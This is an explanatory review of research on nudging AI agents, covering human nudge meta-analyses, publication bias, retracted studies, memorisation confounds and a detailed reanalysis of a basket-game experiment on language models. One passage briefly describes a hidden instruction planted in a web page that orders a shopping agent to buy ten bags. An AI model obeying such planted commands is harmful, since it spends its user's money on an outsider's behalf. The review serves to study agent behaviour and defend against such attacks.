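# Behavioural interventions on AI systems and how far the evidence for them goes

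## What a behavioural intervention on an AI system is and what it can claim

A behavioural intervention on an AI system changes the wording, setting or presentation of a task to alter what the system does, without retraining it or removing any of its options. Most of the ideas come from work on people, whom governments and companies have long tried to steer with defaults, reminders and social cues. Since about 2024, researchers have tried the same methods on AI systems that shop, browse and fill in forms for users.

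Suppose a user tells an AI system to buy a bag of ground coffee. The shop's page lists two bags with similar prices and ratings, and the shop has already ticked the box beside the second. The system puts the second bag in the cart and checks out. Someone deciding whether a tick is a dependable way to steer the system, or a danger to guard against, would want to know whether the tick caused the choice, whether the user got the better coffee, and whether the same thing would happen on another site next month. This example is invented, but it resembles published experiments. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on pages with pre-selected settings, and *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had them pick one of two products in an online shop and add it to the cart.

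### How an agent comes to act on a page

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. An agent is a language model that takes actions on a user's behalf, such as clicking, buying or calling other software. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* similarly limits the term to systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed products, requires in practice that a system can choose its tools and has write access to a computer. A chatbot that can look up coffee prices but cannot click a button is not an agent.

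Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, examined the design of popular web agents and found that they share the same cycle. Software around the model first collects the state of the page as a screenshot, the page's code, or the abbreviated version of the page that browsers generate for assistive technology. It combines this with the user's goal and standing instructions in a single prompt. The model replies with the next action, and the software carries it out in the browser. The cycle repeats until the model's reply marks the task as finished.

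The model receives the tick beside the coffee as a few dark pixels or as a word in the page's code, and processes it together with the request for coffee. The format may matter. Tang and colleagues note that agents working from page code tend to take elements in the order of the code, regardless of visual prominence. The colour or size that makes a design work on people may be absent from what such an agent receives.

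A scenario is one task or choice problem, such as the coffee task with its page and two products. A run is one complete attempt at a scenario by one model, and researchers can repeat a scenario as often as they like. Models usually draw their replies at random from a range of possible ones, so the same agent can buy different coffees on different runs. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a workshop that spring, therefore treats a single response as one draw and sets a minimum standard that researchers report the number of draws and the distribution of responses. More runs give a firmer estimate of how one model behaves in one scenario, but they do not add models or scenarios. The shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues comprise more than 80,000 runs on 17 models, but each set of experiments used only 50 pairs of products, which limits what the results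 can show about products in general.

### Nudges and choice architecture

The vocabulary comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *The Cafeteria*, the introduction to their book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) describe a fictional director of school catering who rearranges the food without changing the menus. She puts carrot sticks at eye level in some schools and French fries in others. In the story, consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as a quarter. They call her a choice architect, and choice architecture is the way options are arranged and described for whoever is choosing.

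Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of how choices are arranged that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option. The definition needs little change for AI systems, where a nudge is a behavioural intervention that changes how options are presented but leaves the options and their payoffs essentially the same. A pre-ticked coffee option is a nudge if unticking it takes one click and prices stay the same.

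Thaler and Sunstein argue that no arrangement of a cafeteria is neutral, since some food has to come first. The same is true of web pages, so an agent in the "no nudge" arm of an experiment still sees one product before the other.

They also describe a nudge as something that influences ordinary people but that "Econs", the perfect reasoners of economics textbooks, would ignore. These experiments are interesting partly because AI agents often don't behave like Econs, as one might expect software to. But an Econ would ignore a tick only if it carried no information. If the shop ticks whatever the customer bought last time, following the tick is sensible rather than a mistake.

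Researchers use the word "nudge" loosely. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) lists "creating incentives" among the choice architect's tools, although the 2008 definition of a nudge excludes significant changes to incentives. The ten cues classed as nudges in the shopping experiments include "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", but an agent that takes this offer is responding to price, because its user gets twice the coffee for the same money.

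The definition of a nudge also leaves open whom it should serve. Interface designs that deceive or manipulate users to the owner's advantage are usually called dark patterns. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer protection networks, which found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined. A tick beside an overpriced coffee can be both a nudge and a dark pattern. Studies of dark patterns therefore provide some of the evidence on whether nudges influence agents' choices.

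### Where behavioural interventions end

Several other measures could change which coffee the agent buys.

| Measure | In the coffee case | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | The shop ticks the second coffee | Changes the presentation; both coffees and their prices stay as they were |
| Direct instruction | The user adds "buy the cheaper one" | States the outcome the user wants |
| Hard restriction | The operator blocks purchases above a set price | Takes options away |
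| Retraining | The developer trains the model further on examples of good purchases | Changes the model itself, and with it later tasks |
| Hidden malicious instruction | Text planted in the page orders the agent to buy ten bags | Passes off an outsider's command as part of the task |

Restrictions and retraining are fairly easy to recognise, because restrictions act on the software around the model and retraining changes the model's parameters. Nudges, instructions and planted commands are harder to tell apart, because they all reach the model as input, and in a web agent they sit in the same prompt.

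For example, one of the two scarcity cues in the shopping experiments reads "This product is available only for the next hour—Buy now!" The first half describes the product and the second half is an order. If agents pick that product more often, we can't tell from the number of purchases which half caused the increase. The other scarcity cue, that the product is a limited edition, is easier to interpret because it contains no order.

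Tang and colleagues distinguish dark patterns from planted commands because dark patterns exploit visual salience, layout and the sequence of steps as well as language. That distinction works for an agent that receives screenshots, but the agents in the shopping experiments received page code without images, and each cue was a line of text under the product's title. There, a nudge differs from an attack only in content. A nudge such as "This product is a best seller!" describes the product, while a planted command tells the agent what to do.

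Prompts that tell a model how to work through a problem are another borderline case. In its report *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation known for applying nudges to public policy, suggests that users ask a model to think step by step. This is grammatically an instruction, but it doesn't tell the model what to choose, so it belongs with behavioural interventions.

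### Sensitivity, benefit and carry-over

A report that a cue "works" on AI agents can mean that the cue changes an agent's behaviour (sensitivity), that the change leads towards a better outcome (benefit), or that the cue keeps having this effect in other settings (carry-over).

To test sensitivity, a researcher only has to compare many runs of the coffee task with no tick, with the tick on the first coffee and with the tick on the second. If the agent buys the second coffee in 50 of 100 runs without a tick and in 80 of 100 with the tick on it, the tick has raised the purchase rate by 30 percentage points. Cherep and colleagues used this three-way design in their shop. Moving the cue from one product to the other matters because an agent may favour the second coffee for its price or position.

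Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, state the problem in general terms. Let π be an agent's policy (its rule for acting), M(π) its score on a task, and φ(π) some property of interest, such as how it makes its decisions. Two agents can have the same score, M(π_A) = M(π_B), but differ in the property, φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), so the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test is a further measurement, B(π), that differs whenever φ does. Suppose the second coffee is ticked and cheaper. An agent that always chooses the ticked coffee and an agent that compares prices will both buy it, and they score the same. Moving the tick to the more expensive coffee distinguishes them, because only the agent that compares prices will still buy the cheaper one.

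To claim that an intervention is beneficial, a researcher also needs a standard for what counts as better. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to leave choosers better off "as judged by themselves", which is workable in a cafeteria because the person who picks the food also eats it. An AI agent picks coffee that somebody else will drink, so the standard has to come from the user or the operator. The researcher has to set it before the runs begin, for example that the coffee be decaffeinated and under ten dollars, and then report the share of runs that meet it with and without the tick.

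Few experiments have a built-in standard for judging whether an intervention improved the agent's choices. In the main shopping experiments, the user had no stated preferences, and the agent was free to decide what made one product better than another. Those runs can show that an intervention changed the agent's choices, but not that it improved them. Further runs added short user profiles, such as a user on a tight budget. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which every choice earns a known number of points, which made it possible to measure whether a nudge helped. Even there, the default was always the option with the most prizes, so an agent that accepted every default would tend to do well without judging the options.

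Showing that an effect carries over requires repeating the test with something changed, such as using another pair of coffees, another wording of the task, another model, or a live shop. An effect that holds under one of these changes may not hold under another. A provider can also update a model between tests, and *AI Behavioral Science* describes findings about proprietary models as "dated observations of a moving target".

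An intervention that benefits users in the laboratory can also harm them in real use, even if agents remain just as sensitive to it. Suppose researchers always put a tick next to the better coffee. The agents follow the tick and their users gain. In a real shop, the merchant decides where the tick goes and may put it next to the coffee with the highest margin. The agents would then follow it as reliably as before, but their users would be worse off.

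### Which studies count

A study is evidence for these claims only if the researchers intervene on an AI system and measure its behaviour. Much of the work called behavioural science for AI does not meet this condition. *AI Behavioral Science* divides the area into three themes: assessing how AI systems behave, using AI as a tool for research on people, and studying how people and AI systems interact. Most of the evidence on interventions comes from the first.

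The Behavioural Insights Team's report discusses how sensitive models are to nudges, but much of it concerns AI's effects on people, which shows how easily the two topics mix. In one study it describes, people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions designed to induce false memories. When an AI chatbot asked the questions, more than a third of the participants reported false memories. The study used the chatbot as a treatment on human subjects, so it is not evidence about how to change what a chatbot does. The same is true of the Team's own research on how persuasive people find AI-written financial scams.

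Simulation studies are less clear-cut. A researcher may give a model the persona of a shopper and show it a discount in order to predict what real shoppers would do. This looks like an experiment on an AI system, and the data may show that the model is sensitive to the discount, but the goal is to match human behaviour, so a model that reproduced every human error would score well. Other studies count only partly as interventions on AI systems. Tang and colleagues tested agents alone, people alone, and people supervising an agent. The agents' results are direct evidence, the people's results give a baseline, and the results from supervised agents reflect the person and agent working together.

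### How the field arose

Before today's agents existed, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Machine behaviour* that researchers study intelligent machines as "a class of actors", much as ethologists study animals in their surroundings. Their examples were news-ranking and pricing algorithms, driverless cars and online dating. They pointed out that the scientists studying these systems were mostly those who had built them, and that these scientists rarely had formal training in experimental methods. They wanted randomised experiments to be central to the new field.

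Language models made a different kind of experiment possible because they can take psychology tests in words. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) collected this work and urged researchers to state hypotheses and design controls that rule out other explanations for a response. They also cautioned that answers to personality and morality questionnaires shift with the prompt, so a result may hold only for one model under one prompt.

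In 2025 the focus moved to agents. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argued that behaviour arises from a model together with its memory, tools and surroundings, and they included designing interventions in the field's method. *AI Behavioral Science* followed in September, with a further draft in November 2026. In their 2026 position paper, Cherep and colleagues treat the agent in its environment, rather than the model alone, as the unit to test.

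A recurring reason for studying behaviour is that outsiders can observe it even when a system's internal workings are obscure. Rahwan and colleagues argued that inputs and outputs are often all the public can see, because companies keep code and training data secret, and that even full access to the code may not allow anyone to predict what a system will do. Hagendorff and colleagues added that behavioural methods work well on very large models and that behaviour is what users encounter.

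This is a good reason to run experiments on agents, but a weaker reason to trust a cue that has passed one. Researchers disagree about how far behavioural evidence can suffice. The coffee experiment is necessary because the agent is opaque, which also makes it hard to see why the tick worked. Without knowing why, a researcher has little basis for predicting which change to the page, the task or the model would stop it working, and has to test them one at a time.

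## What trials of nudges on people lead one to expect

There is a lot of evidence on how nudges affect people, but researchers disagree about how much of it to believe.

### The average effect, before and after correction

In *The effectiveness of nudging*, an influential meta-analysis, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of more than 200 earlier studies with about 2.1 million participants. To compare outcomes as different as savings plans and school lunches, they used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). The average effect was originally published as 0.45. They later corrected 50 of the effect sizes and, as the blog post *How effective is nudging? #3* describes, dropped a few that came from a retracted study. The corrected average is 0.43, which puts the average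 nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of the comparison group.

Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that positive results are published more often than null ones. They judged the bias moderate and kept the uncorrected average as their main result. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, judged it severe and reanalysed the same data. They combined models of how strongly journals favour significant results with models of how effect sizes grow as studies get less precise, giving most weight to the models that best predicted the data. This correction reduced the average effect size from 0.43 to 0.04.

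| Type of nudge | d before correction | d after correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Arrangement of options, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Description of options, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Help with following through, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

For nudges as a whole, "no evidence" means that the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a non-zero one. For descriptions, the evidence against an average effect is strong, because the data are about 34 times as probable if there is no such effect as if there is one. Many of the cues in the shopping experiments, such as the "best seller" line, are descriptions.

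In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They stressed that effects vary enormously between studies, and they named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their title. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (May 2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion after adjusting for publication bias.

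Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages, pointing out that the correction methods assume true effects follow a bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. But 91% of the recorded estimates are positive, so the methods have to infer that many backfires went unpublished. If most nudges instead have small positive effects and a few have large ones, far fewer results are missing. Using only the positive results, the post estimates an average d of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This reasonably supports the claim that some nudges work, but it is less help to someone choosing a nudge, who doesn't know in advance whether theirs will work.

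### Journals and nudge units

A better way to deal with missing results is to find a set of trials with none missing. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. After exclusions, they had 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people. Most tested letters, emails and similar messages, such as a postcard urging residents to bring their homes up to code. They compared these trials with nudge trials published in academic journals.

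The average nudge raised take-up (the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged) by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in journals, and by 1.4 points, an 8% increase over the control group, in trials run by nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. For example, the academic studies more often involved face-to-face contact.

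The journal average included some faulty results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the research-integrity blog Data Colada, read the journal studies with the largest effects. The three largest effects came from one supermarket experiment, in which telling shoppers that organic bananas cost no more than others appeared to triple their share of sales. The experiment compared sales with the previous week's rather than with a randomised control group. After DellaVigna and Linos dropped the problematic studies, the journal average fell to 6.4 points, still more than four times the nudge-unit figure.

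An average gain of 1.4 percentage points is worth having when rewording a letter costs almost nothing. It may understate what nudges can do, because the nudge units could rarely change defaults and the comparison left defaults out. But few people expected the average to be so small. In their earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the median forecaster predicted 4 points for the nudge units. Practitioners, who had presumably seen more failures, predicted 1.95.

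### How publication bias inflates a small literature

The working paper also gives figures that show how the bias arises. The median journal trial had 484 people in each group, compared with 10,006 in the median nudge-unit trial, and trials without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being written up and published.

Suppose a nudge raises take-up from 26% to 28%, a true gain of 2 points, and 100 teams each test it with 484 people per group. Because of chance differences between the groups, the measured gains scatter around 2 points with a standard error of about 2.9 points. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, a measured gain has to be at least about 5.6 points (1.96 standard errors). That is nearly three times the true gain, so a team can reach it only by luck.

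About 10 of the 100 teams will be lucky, and their gains will average about 7 points. If only those 10 publish, readers will conclude that the nudge adds 7 points. If one in ten of the other 90 teams also publishes, the nine extra papers will have an average gain of 1.4 points and bring the published average down to about 4.4. That is still more than double the true effect, even though every team ran an honest trial and reported it accurately.

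With 10,006 people per group, the standard error is about 0.6 points. Around 89 of the 100 teams now get a significant result, and the published average is about 2.1 points even if nearly all the null results go unpublished. Selective publication distorts the published average most when trials are small.

Researchers can also p-hack, trying one analysis after another until a result is significant. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) estimates that in the data of Mertens and colleagues, p-hacking offset 54% of the bias from selective publication rather than adding to it. A plausible reason is that p-hacking gets barely significant results published, while a small trial without p-hacking gets published only if its estimate is large.

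### The honesty signature

The average effect of nudges is a poor guide to the effect of any one nudge, and people who borrow from behavioural science tend to borrow famous findings. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people are more honest when they sign an honesty statement at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. This would be easy to adapt for an agent, which could affirm that its report will be accurate before writing it.

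The original evidence looked good. In the first experiment, 101 participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In a field experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles, which suggested they were being more honest, because low mileage usually means cheaper insurance. By 2020, other peer-reviewed publications had cited the paper 345 times, and governments had put the idea into practice.

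*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants. All five original authors were among its co-authors. One study repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, enough to detect an effect on the share of people cheating one-seventh as large as the original. It found no effect. The team also noticed that the insurer's two groups had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, and they posted the data.

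Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and took their findings to Data Colada, which published the analysis in 2021. Real drivers mostly cover moderate distances, but in this file every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was equally common and nobody had driven further. Customers had supposedly written their mileage by hand, yet round numbers were no more common than any others. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted the paper. Two years later Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, presented evidence that a different person had tampered with the puzzle experiment's data.

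In September 2026, in another case, a journal retracted a 2002 study that had found people work better with evenly spaced deadlines than with ones they set themselves. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that the study had been cited nearly 1,000 times. One of the study's experiments had 20 people per group and found an effect of d = 2.5. Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) note in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that this is larger than the difference in height between men and women.

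Fraud is hard for an outsider to spot, but readers could see from the start that both papers used small groups and reported very large effects. Citation counts would have misled readers about both papers. Anyone applying a finding about people to AI systems should first look for a large, direct replication of it in people.

### Why a real human effect may not transfer

Even if nudges do work on people, the usual explanations for why they work may not apply to a model. Defaults are thought to work partly because changing them takes effort and people may not notice them. A web agent doesn't tire of clicking, and a pre-ticked box is in its input whether or not it stands out. Telling people that most of their neighbours have paid their taxes is thought to work because people want approval, but an agent has no neighbours whose approval it could want.

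The explanations for why nudges work on people are in doubt. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, but not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, or on whether they have been told about the nudge. If limited attention isn't what makes nudges work on people, a model's lack of that limit is no reason to expect nudges to fail on the model.

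Nudges that work on people may also work on language models, because the models learn from text that people wrote, and in that text people buy best sellers and accept recommended settings. A model can pick up these patterns without sharing their human causes. Developers then train most models further on human preferences, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) suggests that this makes their responses more like human judgement. The study tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management. The smallest Qwen model reproduced three of the nine, and the largest reproduced seven.

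On this view, agents could respond to cues as much as people do, or more, and Cherep, Maes and Singh call them "hypersensitive". So the 1.4-point effect from the nudge units is a sensible starting guess for a new nudge on people, but the nudge's effect on an agent could be larger.

### Models that have read the original study

A model may also reproduce a famous effect because its training data included accounts of the experiment and its result. This would look exactly like a successful replication, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that a match that depends on memorised material gives little reason to expect a match in related scenarios. The paper cites a review of 53 studies that used models to simulate people, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios.

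Models can often work out what an experiment is for, even if they don't recall the study. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave current models the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked them to infer each study's purpose. Only 17.3% of the studies of strategic interaction and social dilemmas kept the model unaware of their purpose.

To tell memory from a real response, researchers can run the experiment twice, once in its textbook form and once in a new scenario that has the same structure but resembles no published study. For defaults, the textbook form might be enrolment in a pension plan, and the new one a choice between two settings on an invented irrigation controller, with one already selected. If the effect appears only with the pension plan, the model is probably reproducing its training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) used this design on five classic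 psychological effects and found no single pattern. One effect never appeared in the models, and another grew stronger on the invented material, which memory of the original wording can't explain. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that rewording moral scenarios was enough to make the models' answers stop matching people's.

Other evidence suggests that memorisation is less of a problem than one might fear. *CogGym* (2026) asked models to name the paper behind an experiment from its materials. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time and open-weight models 0.11%, and recognising the study did not seem to affect how closely a model matched the human data. However, a model can absorb a finding without being able to name the paper. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a study that provides stronger evidence. A model's predictions of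 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the human results, and they remained accurate for studies that were not public when the model was trained. But this shows only that the model could predict what people would do, and an agent that predicts that shoppers will accept a default will not necessarily accept it itself.

New scenarios also can't rule out that a model has learned the general lesson that people stick with defaults and is applying it to the irrigation controller. The honesty signature can help test for this kind of learning, because the published claim differs from people's real behaviour. If a model cheats less after signing first in the 2012 puzzle task, but not in an unfamiliar task with the same structure, it is probably reproducing the paper. If it cheats less in both, it may have learned the paper's general claim, or early statements may have more influence on models.

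Checking the training data directly is more conclusive where developers have released it. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested whether simulated participants could improve the analysis of two vaccination trials, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. The open training data of one model, OLMo 2, contained the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one. The simulated participants did not detectably improve the analysis of the Ghanaian trial, whose results the model could not have learned in training.

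An operator's agent seldom does work that looks like a textbook experiment, so a cue that works only when the model recognises the study will fail on an ordinary purchase or expense form.

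## The basket game, the most detailed laboratory study

The most detailed measurements of nudges on language models come from a points game about baskets of prizes. Every choice in the game has a known value, so it can test whether a nudge improves a model's choices as well as whether it changes them.

### How the game works

The game comes from research on people. *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023) used it to test a theory of how nudges change the way people search for information. The player sees a table with a row for each type of prize and a column for each basket. The table lists what each prize is worth. Each cell holds the number of prizes of that type in that basket, and starts out hidden. The player can reveal cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket.

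A basket's reward is the value of each prize times the number of those prizes in the basket, summed over all the prizes. If **p** is the list of prize values and **B**ᵢ the list of counts in basket i, the reward is r = **p** · **B**ᵢ, and the player's net earnings are r minus the cost of the reveals. The prize values in each game add up to 30 points. Counts run from 0 to 10 and average 5, so a random basket is worth 30 × 5 = 150 points on average. The best possible strategy, which takes the cost of each reveal into account, earns about 184.

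Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh turned this into a text game for language models. A question mark stands for each hidden cell, and the model acts by calling functions that reveal a cell, select a basket, or accept or decline a default. The models got nearly the same instructions, quiz and practice rounds as the people had. There were four interventions:

| Intervention | What changes for the player | Trials |
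|---|---|---|
| Default | Before revealing anything, the player can accept or decline the basket with the most prizes in total | 340 |
| Suggestion | A message points to one basket and shows one of its cells free, either at the start or after the player has picked a basket | 320 |
| Highlighting | Cells in one randomly chosen row cost 1 point to reveal instead of 3 | 300 |
| Optimal reveals | Six cells are visible from the start, three of which a computer model has selected to help the player | 300 |

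The trial counts are for each model under each style of prompt and include control games. Temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, was 0.2 wherever the provider allowed a choice. That is low, so the models' behaviour varied less from run to run than it might in ordinary use.

### Three versions of the study

The workshop paper *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2024) tested only the default. The preprint *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, May 2025) tested all four interventions on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The journal version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), added six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which newer releases have since overtaken. It also varied reasoning effort, a setting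 that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

Both later versions take their human baseline from data that Callaway and colleagues had already collected. Those participants earned a cent for every 30 points, or about six cents for a typical game, so the baseline shows how people play for very small stakes.

The preprint and the journal article sometimes give different figures for the same people. People took late suggestions 34% of the time according to the preprint and 25% according to the article. Both figures are regression estimates rather than counts, and the team changed the regression between versions, which probably explains the gap. The figures below come from the preprint unless the text mentions the 2026 article.

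### Defaults

When the game offered a basket as the default, people picked it 88% of the time, compared with 51% in control games without the offer. Most models also picked it near 51% of the time in control games, but several picked it 100% of the time when it was offered as the default. The table shows how often each player ended up with the default when the game offered it, and the average net earnings with and without the offer. GPT-4o Mini's rate comes from the 2026 article.

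| Player | Chose the default | Points without the offer | Points with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 143.0 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| o3-Mini | 100% | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89–91% | 163.0 | 178.3 |
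| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89–91% | 159.6 | 175.6 |

Four models earned exactly the same amount with the offer. They almost certainly accepted every default immediately and paid for no reveals, so they made the same choices in the same games. They earned slightly more than people did, though the difference is not statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues call these models "hypersensitive", which fairly describes how they responded to the cue, but accepting every default was a good way to play.

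The weakest players gained the most from a default. Without one, GPT-4o Mini earned less than a player choosing at random, because it often paid to uncover entire rows or columns. Accepting the default let it skip that search. GPT-4o, which searched better, gained about 17 points, compared with 37 for GPT-4o Mini.

The instructions called the default "the recommended basket" and explained, truthfully, that it pays the most if all the prizes are equally valuable. The player also had to either accept or decline it, whereas a default pension plan takes effect when the employee does nothing. The result is therefore at least as much about how models respond to an explained recommendation as about defaults in the everyday sense, and the experiment had no condition that separated the two.

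Gemini 1.5 Pro shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In the standard version of the game, it never accepted the default when offered it, but it usually chose the same basket later, after paying to look around. It therefore looks averse to defaults if we measure its first response, but about as sensitive to them as people are if we measure its final choices.

### When following a suggestion is a mistake

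Suggestions make a harder test because the game picks the suggested basket at random. People took early suggestions 37% of the time. All eight models took them more often, at rates ranging from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. Whether it was foolish to take them so often depends on what the suggestion reveals.

In one illustration in the preprint, prize A is worth 19 points, prize B is worth 11, and a message recommends basket 6 because it has eight A prizes. Those eight are worth 8 × 19 = 152 points, so even with no B prizes the basket is worth more than the 150-point average of a random basket. With the usual five B prizes, it would be worth 152 + 55 = 207.

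That estimate is slightly too high because the game always reveals the largest count in the suggested basket, so the basket can't have more than eight B prizes. According to the instructions, counts average 5 and usually fall between 3 and 7, which fits the number of heads in ten coin tosses. If each count follows that distribution, the expected number of B prizes drops from 5 to about 4.9, and the basket's expected value drops to about 206.

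A model that takes this suggestion immediately is playing well, because looking further would lose points on average. The player must spend 2 points to reveal the number of A prizes in another basket, and the average gain from looking is only about 0.3 points. Only a nine or a ten would make that basket clearly better, which happens about 1% of the time.

Suppose instead the message is that basket 6 has six B prizes. If six is the largest count in the basket, the expected number of A prizes is only about 4.3 and the basket is worth about 148 points, so following the message is slightly worse than picking a basket at random. A player who assumes five A prizes would expect 66 + 95 = 161 points, which looks better than average. The instructions didn't mention the rule about the largest count, so neither people nor models could be expected to correct this estimate. They could still see that 161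 is less than a good search usually earns.

Over many games the good and bad suggestions cancel out. A player who takes every early suggestion without looking earns 150 points on average, the same as choosing at random, while people in these games averaged 172. The mistake is taking suggestions regardless of which prize they mention and how many of that prize there are.

### Late suggestions

A late suggestion adds a sixth basket after the player has already picked one of five. Most models took it more often than people, who took it 34% of the time. The exceptions were Gemini 1.5 Flash at 13% and o3-Mini at 15%. In the 2026 article, the exceptions are Gemini 2.5 Flash at 13% and o3-Mini at 7%, while many other models took between 42% and 77% of late suggestions.

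Cherep and colleagues describe the low rates as another form of hypersensitivity, arguing that the timing of a suggestion doesn't change its value. The suggested basket is worth the same whenever it is offered, but a player who gets the suggestion late has more to lose by taking it. The alternative by then is a basket that the player may have paid to find, rather than an unexplored table.

A simple benchmark suggests that the low rates may be sensible. If a player always held the best of the first five baskets, a random sixth would beat it in one game out of six, or 17% of the time. Real players don't always find the best basket, so the right rate for someone who searches well is somewhat higher, but probably still closer to the rates of the two exceptions than to 77%. But these models didn't necessarily play well overall. In the preprint's games with late suggestions, every model except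 Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned significantly less than people.

### Good cues and bad cues

Comparing how often a model follows cues to good options with how often it follows cues to bad ones tests its judgement better than the overall rate does. People accepted the default at the outset less often than most models did, but they accepted it equally often whether or not it was the best basket, which suggests they were less discerning about defaults than one might expect.

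The preprint is inconsistent about late suggestions. Its main text describes all the models as switching to the new basket even when it was worse than the one they held, but the caption to the relevant chart makes an exception for o3-Mini and for the Gemini and Claude models, which leaves only three of the eight. Judging a choice by the hidden values is also a problem. The basket with eight A prizes is an excellent bet, so a model that switches to it has made a good decision even in the games where that basket turns out to be worse than the player's first choice.

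Highlighting gives the clearest comparison, although it is not strictly a nudge, because it reduces the points charged for a reveal from 3 to 1. This changes the player's incentives, much like the "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer in the shopping experiments. People made their first reveal in the highlighted row 58% of the time without the discount and 81% of the time with it. Most models followed the discount less often than people did, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro (98%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (93%) and o3-Mini (88%) followed it more often.

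The 2026 article splits these results by whether the discounted row contained the most valuable prize. When it did, people started with that row 94% of the time, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only 24% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 1%, presumably because both often chose a basket without revealing much. When the discounted row held a less valuable prize, people started there 57% of the time, while eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, did so between 83% and 100% of the time. People responded to the lower value of the discounted information, but these models mostly didn't.

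Some of those choices were reasonable. Cherep and colleagues count the discount as misleading whenever it is on any row but the most valuable. Suppose the prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points, as in another of the preprint's illustrations, and the discount is on the 13-point row. Under the coin-toss assumption, a first reveal in that row improves the player's choice by about 8.0 points on average and costs 1, a net gain of 7.0. A first reveal in the 16-point row improves it by 9.8 points and costs 3, a net gain of 6.8. Starting with the discounted row is slightly better, but the study would count it as following a misleading discount. If the discount were on the 1-point row, a reveal there would cost more than it was worth. Following misleading discounts 100% of the time therefore still indicates poor judgement, but the ideal rate is above zero.

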